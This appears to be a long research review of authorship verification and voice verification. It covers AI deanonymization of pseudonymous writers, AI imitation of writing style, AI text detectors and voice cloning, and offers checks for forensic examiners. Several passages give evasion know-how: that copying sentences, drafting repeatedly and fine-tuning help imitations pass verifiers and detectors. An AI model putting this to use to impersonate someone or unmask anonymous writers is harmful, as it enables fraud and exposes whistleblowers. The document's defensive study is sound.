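These distances are meaningful only within the model that produced them. Gupta and Ishihara also tried a version of LUAR trained on a different set of Reddit posts, and its best threshold was 0.200. A distance of 0.23 would be a match in the first version but not in this one.

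The area under the curve was 0.961, which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair is closer together than a randomly chosen different-author pair. A useless method would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. In a real case the analyst has only one pair and has to decide whether it is close enough, so 0.961 does not mean the method would be right 96 percent of the time.

The two groups overlapped, so any threshold misclassifies some pairs. If the distances in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the published figures would imply that a threshold midway between the means accepts about 89 percent of same-author pairs and 11 percent of different-author pairs. A match would then be about 8 times as likely if the texts had the same author as if they had different authors. The real curves probably differ in width, since the best threshold was not quite midway, but the estimate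 is good enough to show that a match is modest evidence. If Anna has five innocent colleagues and each has an independent 11 percent chance of matching the complaint, the chance that at least one matches is about 44 percent.

Reporting only whether two texts match also loses information. Distances of 0.10 and 0.26 both fall below the threshold, but the smaller distance is much stronger evidence of a common author. Reporting a calibrated likelihood ratio preserves that difference.

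### Short texts and missing authors

Most disputed messages are shorter than 700 words. Hamilton would leave "upon" out of about three in four 100-word notes, so its absence from one would favour Madison by only about 1.3 to 1, compared with 290 to 1 for the 2,000-word essay. *PersonalBench* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested LUAR on blogs. The area under the curve was 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 for five pooled posts by each author. An analyst with one short email can sometimes find other messages from the same sender to pool with it, provided there is good reason to think one person sent them all.

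Comparing more text doesn't help if the real author is not among the candidates. An analyst who ranks six employees by similarity to the complaint will always find a closest match, even if a seventh wrote it. Setting a minimum similarity threshold allows the analyst to conclude that nobody matches, but this is unreliable at a false match rate of 11 percent.

Even the Federalist case may have this problem. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues that many of the 12 essays, perhaps all, were collaborations. Mosteller and Wallace compared Hamilton with Madison, so their odds of 210 to 1 or more strongly favor Madison over Hamilton but do not rule out an essay that Madison wrote and Hamilton revised. They had a related difficulty with one of the three essays already known to be joint work. Madison's notes suggested that he had borrowed much of it from another writer, possibly Sir William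 Temple, and they wondered whether Temple's words had weakened the result.

### Recognising an author without a list of suspects

All these methods start with a named author and a sample of that author's work. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that an AI model could sometimes identify an author without being given either. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that when she gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from her unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asked who wrote it, the model named her. She had turned off the features that might have given it information about her, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer.

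The passage was the start of a political column, which limits the number of likely authors, so she tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. Other companies' models usually did worse. ChatGPT attributed the television passage to the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini attributed it to the blogger Scott Alexander.

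Others have repeated the experiment. In *Claude knows who you are*, a self-described minor internet personality reports that Claude identified them from a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject they had hardly mentioned in public. The blogger also told Claude in the prompt that it had identified them before from published work. This was a useful hint, but the blogger could not get a correct answer from it alone. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training.

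One reader of Piper's article could not get Claude to name Piper at first, because it kept naming writers from a list of favourites in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

Claude did not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. For one such friend, it guessed Piper and another member of the same online chat group, and for other passages it guessed other mutual friends. Piper suggests that people pick up stylistic habits from those around them. Another reader suspected that Claude named Piper because she was known for playing this guessing game. Either way, a model that must name somebody can only name people it has information about, so it will tend to attribute an obscure writer's work to a better-known writer with a similar style.

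A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems until someone measures how often the model gives the same name for other people's writing. If Claude names Piper for nearly all of her own passages but also for one in five by her friends, it is only about five times as likely to name her when she wrote the passage as when a friend did. None of these informal tests measured that rate. The model's explanations aren't reliable evidence either, since Piper found that they were often nonsense. Claude once justified its answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed.

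### Identifying people by what they say

Larger experiments do measure wrong answers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts. It reports precision, the share of the system's answers that were correct, and recall, the share of people who could be found that the system correctly identified. The system can decline to answer, so making it more cautious raises precision and lowers recall.

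They first collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of them, a recall of 67 percent at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In three larger tests, a system matched accounts against a fixed pool of candidates, with these results:

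| Accounts to be linked | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| The same people's posts in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Earlier and later halves of the same Reddit accounts, at least a year apart | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Some of these figures probably overstate the danger to people who take care to stay anonymous, since people who link a forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide who they are. Every account in the table also had a true match among the candidates, which an investigator could not count on. Lermen and colleagues addressed this by adding Reddit accounts with no match. They estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still identify about 9 percent of the accounts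 that had one, with 90 percent of its matches correct.

The system relied mainly on content rather than style. In the test with Reddit accounts split by time, a model first summarised each account as a list of traits. It was instructed to look for details such as a home city, a profession, pets and unusual hobbies, and to leave out a sarcastic tone or frequent swearing because these were too common to be useful. In the film test, the system used only film reviews. At 90 percent precision, it found 3 percent of the people who had discussed one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

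An analyst of style would exclude much of this, because a shared interest in beekeeping doesn't show that two texts have the same author. For someone trying to unmask an account, though, that interest is excellent evidence when combined with a home town and a job. Piper's experiments fall between these cases, because a political column offers clues in both its style and its subject matter. Even her application essay mentioned competitive debating, which she thought might have helped Claude identify her.

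### Why recognition does not authenticate a message

Some of the writers in all these tests had removed their names, but none were imitating anyone else. The tests show that style and content can expose an author who doesn't disguise them, such as a whistleblower with a long-running blog. We can learn much less from these results about whether a message was written by the person whose name is on it.

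Suppose Piper's editor receives an email in her style asking him to send her fee to a new account. The values of 8 for a match against other reviewers and 14 against other Enron employees came from comparisons with people who had no reason to sound like the claimed author. A fraudster would have a reason and could use Piper's published articles as samples, so the editor can't use either figure to decide how far to trust the email. Personal details don't help much either, because a fraudster can read about her interests as easily as an AI agent can. Piper's large body of public writing makes her easier both to recognise and to copy than her friends who publish little.

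## How to test a writing match against imitation

If an email in Piper's style passes an authorship test, her editor needs to know how often a deliberate imitation would pass the same test. Researchers have measured this rate in several ways, with results from 0 to almost 100 percent. Most of the variation comes from what the imitator had to work with and who or what judged the imitation.

### Imitation by hand

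Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife and then wrote as her, noticed her semicolons but not how she used them. Zeng and Nini list other killers who wrote as their victims. The murderers of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005 texted the victims' families from the victims' phones, and in 2009 Christopher Birks used his murdered wife's phone to text himself and some of her friends. Some recipients believed such messages for a while, but linguists detected the imitations. We can't use these cases to estimate how often human imitation works, because a forgery that convinced everybody would not be on the list.

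Brennan and Greenstadt avoided that problem by running an experiment, reported in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009). Participants with no training in linguistics or stylometry spent 30 to 40 minutes imitating another author. Their imitations succeeded 68 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the stylometric technique. If those techniques accepted 90 percent of genuine texts, a genuine text would have been at most 1.3 times as likely to match as an imitation. This was early work in what Brennan, Greenstadt and Sadia Afroz later called adversarial stylometry, the study of how authorship tests perform when writers try to defeat them.

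Starbuck had a harder job than these participants, who had to fool a program with 40 minutes of writing. He had to keep up the imitation for almost three years, and the linguists who read his emails already suspected an impostor.

### Imitation by prompting

In several tests, language models did worse at imitating a writer's style than an amateur with 40 minutes. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in the target's style. The texts were work emails, text messages and tweets. Their four prompts ranged from one sentence to a long procedure in which the model made three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts and voted again. They then ran six verification methods on the results, including LambdaG, LUAR and a version of the impostors method.

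Most of the likelihood ratios favoured a different author. The methods rejected the imitated tweets most firmly and the imitated emails least firmly. One neural network, AdHominem, gave ratios close to 1, which favour neither the same author nor a different one. The long procedure had no consistent advantage over the single sentence.

Some of the methods looked better than they were. LUAR rejected imitated emails 69 percent more often than it rejected ordinary emails by the wrong person. Since it can't have rejected more than 100 percent of the imitations, it must have rejected at most 59 percent of those ordinary emails. It handled the imitations well, but it would have been a poor way to tell one employee from another.

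Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model read three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. It did this four times for each of 100 reviewers. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR distance from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the threshold for a match.

| Model | Imitation success rate |
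|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Most of the failures missed by a wide margin. GPT 5.2's imitations were on average 0.449 from the target's reviews, compared with 0.371 for reviews by two different people, so they were less like the target's reviews than a random stranger's would be. Claude's imitations, at 0.377, were about as far away as a stranger's. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about 11 percent of strangers' reviews pass this test without any attempt at imitation, which is about four times Claude's rate.

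Gemini did much better, largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. The other prompt included an instruction not to copy any sentences or phrases, but the number fell only to 690. For comparison, Gupta and Ishihara split each person's six real reviews into two halves and looked for sentences that appeared in both. They found 58 across all 100 people. Gemini also copied some sentences with small changes. One reviewer had asked why they hadn't thought of a certain brand before buying "the Proctor-Silex", and Gemini repeated the sentence but replaced that name with "the off-brand torture device".

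Gupta and Ishihara don't consider copying sentences genuine imitation of style, which is fair if the question is whether a model has learned how somebody writes. But copying can still help a fraudster, because a copied sentence is in the target's style and can raise the score on a test that measures only style.

Gemini was best at imitating reviewers whose own reviews were most alike, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between the spread of a person's reviews and the distance of the imitations. An unusual style did not reliably protect a reviewer from imitation. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of 2,144, so Gemini would probably have succeeded less often with typical reviewers.

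The table covers models from one winter, and stronger models have since followed, so its results may not hold for newer ones. It also gives little reason to think that general ability predicts success at imitation. GPT 5.2 Pro was a more expensive and capable version of GPT 5.2, and neither succeeded once in 400 attempts.

### Why some studies report much higher rates

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, also had GPT-4o imitate people from the Enron email collection, and their verifiers accepted 96 percent of the imitations. Zeng and Nini had used the same model and collection and found that most imitations failed.

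The difference probably comes from what the model had to write about. Wang and colleagues summarised a real message and gave the model the summary and five other samples of the author's writing. The verifiers then compared the model's version with the original message, so the two texts had the same content. Zeng and Nini started from someone else's text, so its content did not point to the target, and they masked the topic for three of their six methods.

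Wang and colleagues also ran some of the models with only the summary. These models had never seen the author's style, but the verifiers accepted most of their news articles and emails anyway:

| Genre | Accepted with five samples | Accepted with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

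For news articles, the samples raised the success rate by only a few points. A journalist who always covers the same companies is easy to recognise by subject, and a verifier trained on such articles can do well without learning much about style. The samples helped more with emails and roughly doubled the success rate for blogs, but most blog imitations still failed. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference, so a long record of published writing may not help a prompted model much more than a short one.

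These high rates still matter in practice. The fraudulent invoice email at the start of this report mentioned a real exchange from a few weeks earlier. Someone who has read a director's mailbox can supply the right contract, colleagues and dates, and a verifier that scores content would count these details as evidence that the director wrote the email. Masking the topic removes much of the impostor's advantage.

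Content probably also helps explain the highest match rate. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, gave models the first half of a student's essay and asked them to continue it. Their verifier matched 99.9 percent of the continuations to the student. The verifier relied partly on an embedding model made to compare the meaning of sentences, and an essay usually keeps to one subject.

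Other success rates are hard to compare because of how the studies define success. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of up to 78 percent for imitation. The study started with pairs of texts that a verifier had correctly judged to be by different authors. A model then rewrote one text in the style of the other's author, and the attempt succeeded if the verifier changed its answer. This excludes pairs that the verifier had wrongly judged to be by the same author before the rewriting. The 78 percent is also a maximum, for one author of fan fiction, and comes from a single verifier and passages of about 250 words.

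Alperin and colleagues used small models that anyone can download, so their result shows that a weak imitator can sometimes defeat a verifier that performs well on ordinary texts, but not that this usually happens. Their attempts to hide an author's style did better, reaching a maximum of 92 percent. Hiding is easier because a writer can change their style in any direction, while an imitator has to match one particular person's style.

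### Fine-tuned imitations and human readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. AI models got the same instructions, including 20 excerpts from each author and a description of the author's style. The prompted models had no training on the author's work beyond any that might have been in their training data from the internet. Readers saw a human imitation and an AI imitation, both unlabelled, beside a real passage by the author, and chose the imitation that better captured the style.

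When the models only had the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations and chose the AI passage about 29 percent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and readers chose the AI passage about 74 percent of the time. The odds ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16, where 1 would mean no preference and higher numbers favour AI. This ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, so 8.16 does not mean that readers chose the AI passage eight times as often.

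Readers without training in creative writing were less critical of the AI imitations than the experts were. They had no clear preference between human imitations and those from prompted AI (odds ratio 1.06), and after fine-tuning they preferred the AI versions about 80 percent of the time (odds ratio 16.65). A clerk reading an email is more like these readers than the experts. She may know her director's style better than they knew Atwood's, but she is probably not comparing his emails side by side.

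The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author. The output shared little wording with the authors' original excerpts, so fine-tuning did not succeed by copying long passages. The amount of training text made no clear difference to how readers judged the results. But even the cheapest run, at $25, covered roughly 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several books' worth. We can infer little from the study about what fine-tuning could do with a few hundred emails, which is what an impostor might have for a typical employee.

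The readers also had a different task from an authorship examiner's. They judged which of two imitations was better, so a reader could prefer the AI's version of Rushdie to a student's and still recognise both as fakes. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not report whether verification methods would have attributed the fine-tuned passages to the imitated authors, so they give no imitation success rate for the formula.

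### What AI detectors add

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, without comparing it with any particular author's writing. In that experiment, the detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so Pangram's 3 percent is a single passage and its true rate could be several times higher, but the drop is still far too large to be luck.

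Detectors work better against text produced by prompting, though imitation makes that text harder to detect too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026. Its researchers collected passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author and asked for a new piece in the same style. They also used a plain prompt of a few words to ask for a piece on the same subject.

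| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Miss rates varied widely by genre. Pangram missed 1 percent of the imitated fiction but 25 percent of the imitated scientific writing, including 48 percent of Gemini's. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for the habits that identify AI writing. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" human and AI writing as a miss. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 to 6 percent.

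A text can pass authorship verification and still fail an AI detector. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the verifiers accepted 95 percent of the news articles that GPT-4o wrote from samples, but GPTZero classified fewer than one in 1,000 of them as human.

### What a match is worth against an imitator

If everyone who might be posing as the author is an imitator, the formula from earlier becomes simply t / s, the true match rate divided by the imitation success rate. With t at 0.9, the experiments give these ratios:

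| Imitation | Success rate (s) | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 imitating reviews (Gupta and Ishihara) | 2.5% | 36 |
| Several models imitating blogs (Wang and colleagues) | 17–21% | 4 to 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro imitating reviews (Gupta and Ishihara) | 32.5% | 2.8 |
| Best result for fan fiction (Alperin and colleagues) | 78% | 1.2 |
| Several models imitating emails of known content (Wang and colleagues) | 96–97% | 0.9 |

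The value of 0.9 for t is an assumption, but it is close to the 89 percent estimated for LUAR on Amazon reviews and to the accuracy of the verifiers used by Wang and colleagues. The last ratio is below 1 only because the verifiers accepted a slightly larger share of imitations than the 90 percent assumed for genuine texts. In practice, a match with that ratio is no evidence of who wrote the text.

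In the first row, a match would be worth 36 against somebody using Claude, whereas on the same reviews it was worth about 8 against people who weren't imitating anyone. A match therefore makes it easier to rule out a poor imitator than someone writing in their own style. An examiner who left imitation out of the calculation would understate the evidence if the possible imitator used Claude, and overstate it nearly threefold if they used Gemini.

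A success rate of zero does not make a match conclusive either. GPT 5.2 failed in all 400 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of about 0.75 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of failing that many independent attempts. An examiner could therefore claim a ratio of at most about 120 against that model on that kind of text.

If an examiner doesn't know which model an impostor would have used, averaging the six rates in the earlier table would be wrong, because the impostor might have tried several models and kept the one that worked. Zeng and Nini note, but did not test, that more determined attackers could use a verifier's own scores to improve their imitations. Making more drafts can also help, as it does with voice clones. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, 28 independent drafts would give about an even chance that at least one passes, though the real chance would vary between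 targets because some people are much easier to imitate.

None of these ratios apply to a clerk who has no verifier. The relevant rate for her is how often an imitation would convince a hurried reader who knows the director slightly. The general readers' preferences suggest that this rate could be high even for text that a program would reject. Her impression that a style is familiar should therefore count for less than an examiner's measured match.

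### Authors who draft with AI

A verifier might reject an imitation because the text lacks the target's habits, or because it has habits that no human author in the comparison has. Zeng and Nini suspect that the second reason helps explain their results, given GPT-4o's unusually varied vocabulary. LUAR may have been acting partly as an AI detector, though it wasn't designed as one.

The reviews in Gupta and Ishihara's study support this suspicion. Apart from Gemini, the models generally repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers repeated themselves. Claude's 200 reviews under each prompt contained 11 to 17 sentences identical to ones in the samples, and GPT 5.2's contained two or three. Gupta and Ishihara also trained a program to sort reviews into seven groups, one for humans and one for each model. It sorted about 87 percent of all the reviews correctly, and more than 95 percent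 of the human ones.

Jemama and Kumar seem to have found the opposite, since AI essays that matched a student's style were more predictable than human ones. The matched AI essays had an average perplexity of 15.2, compared with 29.5 for the human essays. Perplexity is higher when a language model is worse at predicting the next word. The two findings are compatible because a text can contain many different words and still be predictable at each point. Both traits could distinguish AI writing from an individual author's, whichever author it was imitating.

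This protection works only if genuine authors don't write like machines. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues studied 81 people who chose writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some texts alone. For the others, they gave the details to an OpenAI model and edited its draft until it sounded like them.

Editing brought the AI drafts closer to each person's own unassisted writing, as measured by LUAR, and further from typical AI text. But the edited texts were still closer to AI text than to the person's own writing, and more like other people's edited drafts than like anything the same person had written alone. The participants did not seem to notice, and rated their edited texts just as true to their style as the ones they wrote themselves. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future,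 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft.

LUAR may have underestimated how closely the edited texts matched each person's own style. It could compare them with only two unassisted texts per person, written for different tasks, so an apology might have been compared with a eulogy. Still, the participants had good reason to remove the AI's style but failed. A director who asks a chatbot for a routine email about an invoice would probably try less hard.

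Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of the emails a director writes alone and 2.5 percent of AI imitations. His emails are then 36 times as likely as imitations to be accepted, and imitations are nearly 10 times as likely as his emails to be rejected. If he starts editing AI drafts and the verifier accepts only 40 percent of those, the ratios fall to 16 and about 1.6. Both results become weaker evidence of who wrote an email, even though the imitations are no better, because his own emails now fail for the same reason that imitations do.

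An examiner could add the director's edited drafts to the known samples. This would probably raise the true match rate again, but the samples would then contain some of the chatbot's style as well as his. An impostor who used the same chatbot would partly match them without imitating the director. So would a colleague who used it honestly, because chatbot drafts edited by different people resemble one another. If the whole office drafts with one chatbot, the false match rate may rise along with the imitation success rate.

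### Checks an examiner can run

An examiner can start by asking how the claimed author writes and which of the author's work an impostor could have read. An author who never uses AI needs a different comparison from one who edits AI drafts every day. The examiner should also ask when any AI use began, since the author may have started using a chatbot between the dates of the known samples and the questioned text. If the author does use one, the examiner should compare the questioned text with the assisted and unassisted samples separately to see which it matches.

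The next check is to search for copied wording by comparing the questioned text with all the claimed author's known writing that an impostor might have seen, not only the samples chosen for the style test. Gupta and Ishihara looked for identical or nearly identical sentences and for shared three-word sequences. Searching for shared sequences can catch a copied sentence in which only a product's name has changed.

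Copying is suspicious only if it exceeds the author's usual repetition. Many people paste the same paragraph into every invoice reminder, and a match on such a paragraph shows little either way. The examiner therefore needs to measure how much the author's genuine texts overlap with one another. If the questioned text overlaps with them far more than that, it's worth removing the shared sentences and running the verifier again on the rest. If the match disappears, it depended on words that anyone with access to the old emails could have pasted. Unusually low overlap can also be a warning, since most of the models reused fewer phrases than real reviewers did, though an email may have no repeated phrases simply because it is short.

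An AI detector can help if the author writes without AI. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, so a flag would be strong evidence that such an author did not write the text alone. The lack of a flag is much weaker evidence. Pangram missed one in ten prompted imitations overall, so the lack of a flag favors the author over a prompted imitation by a likelihood ratio of about 10. The ratio is only about 2 for Gemini's scientific writing, and for the fine-tuned passages tested by Chakrabarty and colleagues it is close to 1, which means the result is almost no evidence either way. The examiner also shouldn't multiply this ratio by the verifier's as if the two were independent. If LUAR rejects imitations partly because they look machine-made, an imitation that Pangram misses may be more likely to pass LUAR as well.

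A more direct approach is to test the verifier on imitations of the claimed author. The examiner has current AI models write these, using only material that an impostor could have had, and adds them to the comparison pool. The imitations should match the questioned text in length and genre, and be about similar subjects. The share of them that the verifier accepts is an estimate of s for this author. This is better than borrowing a rate from Amazon reviews, because the rate depends so much on how consistently the person writes. The examiner also needs fresh genuine texts by the author to estimate t under the same conditions.

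The number of imitations tested limits what the examiner can conclude. If the verifier rejects all of 20 imitations, the true success rate of imitation could still be as high as about 14 percent, which supports a ratio of only about 6. If it rejects all of 100, the rate could be as high as about 3 percent, which supports a ratio of about 30. These calculations assume that the imitations are independent, so 100 slight variations on one draft would not count as 100 tests. The examiner also needs to repeat the test when better models appear.

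The imitations are also useful as part of the pool in the impostors method. Without them, an AI imitation may pass because nobody else in the pool sounds like the author. With them, a questioned text that is closer to the imitations than to the genuine samples is suspect, even if it passed against human writers. This works best on text from the kinds of models that produced the imitations. In the experiment by Gupta and Ishihara, the sorting program recognised fewer than three in four of Gemini's reviews, and most often mistook the rest for human writing.

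Starbuck's semicolons suggest one more check, which needs a linguist rather than a program. An imitator, human or AI, is likely to copy an author's most noticeable habits. The linguist can list those habits before reading the questioned text, then see whether the match depends on them and whether the text uses them as the author does.

Finally, the examiner should report how well the match distinguishes the suspected author from both someone writing in their own style and a deliberate imitator. If the figures for Amazon reviews applied to Anna's complaint, the report could say that the match is about 8 times as likely if Anna wrote the complaint as it would be if a colleague had written it in their own style, but only 2.8 times as likely as it would be if someone had used Gemini 3 Pro to imitate her from three samples. On the scale suggested by the Forensic Science Regulator, 2.8 is too low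 to help decide between Anna and an imitator.

The report should also name the models, the writing samples they were given and the date of the test. Describing the alternative only as "imitation by AI" is too broad, because a ratio measured against prompted models gives no information about a fine-tuned one. If Anna were a novelist with ten published books, the examiner would need to fine-tune a model on them and test its imitations too, or state that the ratio does not cover imitation by a fine-tuned model.

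## How to judge a familiar voice when voices can be cloned

Customers of the Irish bank AIB can identify themselves over the phone by saying "My Voice is my Password", and software checks whether the voice is theirs. According to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, a voiceprint is as unique to a person as a fingerprint. Even if that is true, a unique voice can still be easy to copy.

### How speaker verification works

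The customer must first enrol. AIB's staff confirm the caller's identity in the usual way, then ask the caller to repeat the phrase so that the software can store a voiceprint. In most modern systems the voiceprint is an embedding, which a neural network makes from speech much as LUAR makes one from text. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train the network beforehand on a large collection of voices, so that it picks up what distinguishes one speaker from another.

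On a later call, the software makes an embedding of the new speech and compares it with the stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used for texts, so a higher number means a closer match. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software accepts the caller.

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers. Suppose a bank tries the software on 1,000 genuine calls and 1,000 calls from strangers. It might reject 5 customers and accept 60 strangers at a threshold of 0.4, reject 20 customers and accept 20 strangers at 0.5, and reject 60 customers and accept 5 strangers at 0.6. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of customers rejected equals the share of strangers accepted, which in this example is 2 percent.

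Researchers like the equal error rate because it sums up a system in one number. Kato notes that recent systems have rates below 1 percent on VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity recordings. But few banks would let in one stranger in 100, so most would set a higher threshold, which would also reject more of their own customers.

The oldest attack on these systems is to play back a recording of the right person, which requires no cloning. Kamel and colleagues date it to the 1990s, when researchers used it to fool early verifiers. A fixed phrase like AIB's makes this easier, because one recording of the customer saying it may be enough. Asking for a new sentence on every call would stop simple playback, but a text-to-speech program can say any sentence in a copied voice.

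### How often clones pass

The clone acceptance rates cited earlier come from an experiment by Hong and colleagues with 25 men and 25 women who spoke Mandarin. The researchers trained three free cloning programs on 20 minutes of each person's speech, then generated 20 minutes of fake speech per person with each program. They tested the clones on a voice verifier whose threshold accepted only 0.01 percent of ordinary impostors.

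| Program | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text to speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text to speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Changes one speaker's voice into another's | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Hong and colleagues don't report how often the verifier accepted the real speakers, but it can be roughly estimated from the similarity scores. Slightly more than half of the GPT-SoVITS clones passed and slightly fewer than half of the RVC clones did, so the threshold was probably between the two groups' average scores, at a little under 0.6. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to the paper, so most real speakers should have passed.

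Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that clones can easily bypass commercial verification systems, but they tested a verifier they had trained themselves, not a commercial product. They used the published ECAPA-TDNN design and the VoxCeleb recordings, which are mostly in English. A bank's system might do better on Mandarin or have other protections. The two text-to-speech programs also had much more speech to learn from than they need, so an impostor with one short voicemail would probably succeed less often than the clones in this test did.

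Clones can also match the wrong person. Kato tested what happens when an investigator tries to find out whose voice was cloned by comparing a suspicious recording with a list of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Some recordings were clones of people not on the list. A general-purpose verifier trained on English speech matched about half of these to an unrelated actor. A verifier trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the share to between 1.5 and 10 percent. Kato attributes the false matches to trained voices resembling one another and to each actor performing in many styles. A long list also gives a clone more chances to match somebody, so an actor identified this way could be falsely accused.

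### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank can add a second program that estimates whether speech came from a human or a machine, regardless of whose voice it resembles. Synthesis programs tend to leave small irregularities in the sound, which the detector learns to recognise from examples of real and fake speech.

Hong and colleagues trained such a detector on clones from their three programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83 percent on new speakers cloned with the same programs, but 24.84 percent on speech from eight other synthesis systems. At the higher rate, the detector misses about a quarter of the fakes and flags about a quarter of the real recordings. A real recording is then only about 3 times as likely as a fake to be labeled "real", compared with about 120 times for the familiar programs.

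The second test was small, with 157 real and 169 synthetic clips, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Most of the synthetic clips came from systems that the public could not download or could hear only in demonstrations, and developers tend to choose their best clips for demonstrations. Still, the rise from under 1 percent to about 25 percent is much too large to be due to chance.

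Hong and colleagues think the detector had mostly memorised the traces of the programs it trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector did fairly well on two English collections of fake speech from 2021, with equal error rates of 3.48 and 4.59 percent. Its training data was all in Mandarin and included no speech from the programs behind those fakes. The newer systems may have been harder to detect because their speech is more natural. Hong and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that many involved realistic rhythm and breathing.

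But even an unrealistic fake can fool a detector. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports that one of the two kinds of fake that were hardest for its detector to catch came from MaryTTS, a speech program from the 2000s. A clerk would probably notice something wrong with such a voice, so having a person listen as well can help.

Background noise is another problem on the phone. It raised the equal error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83 to 16.24 percent, and training the detector on noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55 percent. Compressing the sound into common audio formats made almost no difference.

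Even a detector that always recognizes synthetic speech can lead to the wrong conclusion about who is speaking. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who have lost the ability to speak and use a device with a clone of their own voice. If one of them phones a bank that rejects synthetic speech, the detector will correctly flag the call and the bank will turn away a real customer.

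### Results when software makes both checks

The more favourable evidence comes from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech. The latest edition used speech that volunteers recorded outside studios and more advanced fakes than earlier editions. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports that the organisers' own detectors, which had worked well in previous years, had equal error rates above 29 percent. Teams limited to the supplied training data did better, with the XMUspeech detector reaching 20.45 percent. Results were better in a second category, which also allowed outside data and pre-trained models.

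In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used the competition's recordings to build systems that check the speaker's identity and look for fakes at the same time. They trained on fakes made by eight methods and tested on fakes made by 16 others, seven of which were designed to mislead the software. The test had 737 speakers and about 680,000 recordings.

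They compared a system that combines the scores of two separately trained checks with one that trains the two checks together:

| System | Equal error rate against fakes | Equal error rate against strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks trained separately | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Checks trained together | 7.6% | 8.0% |

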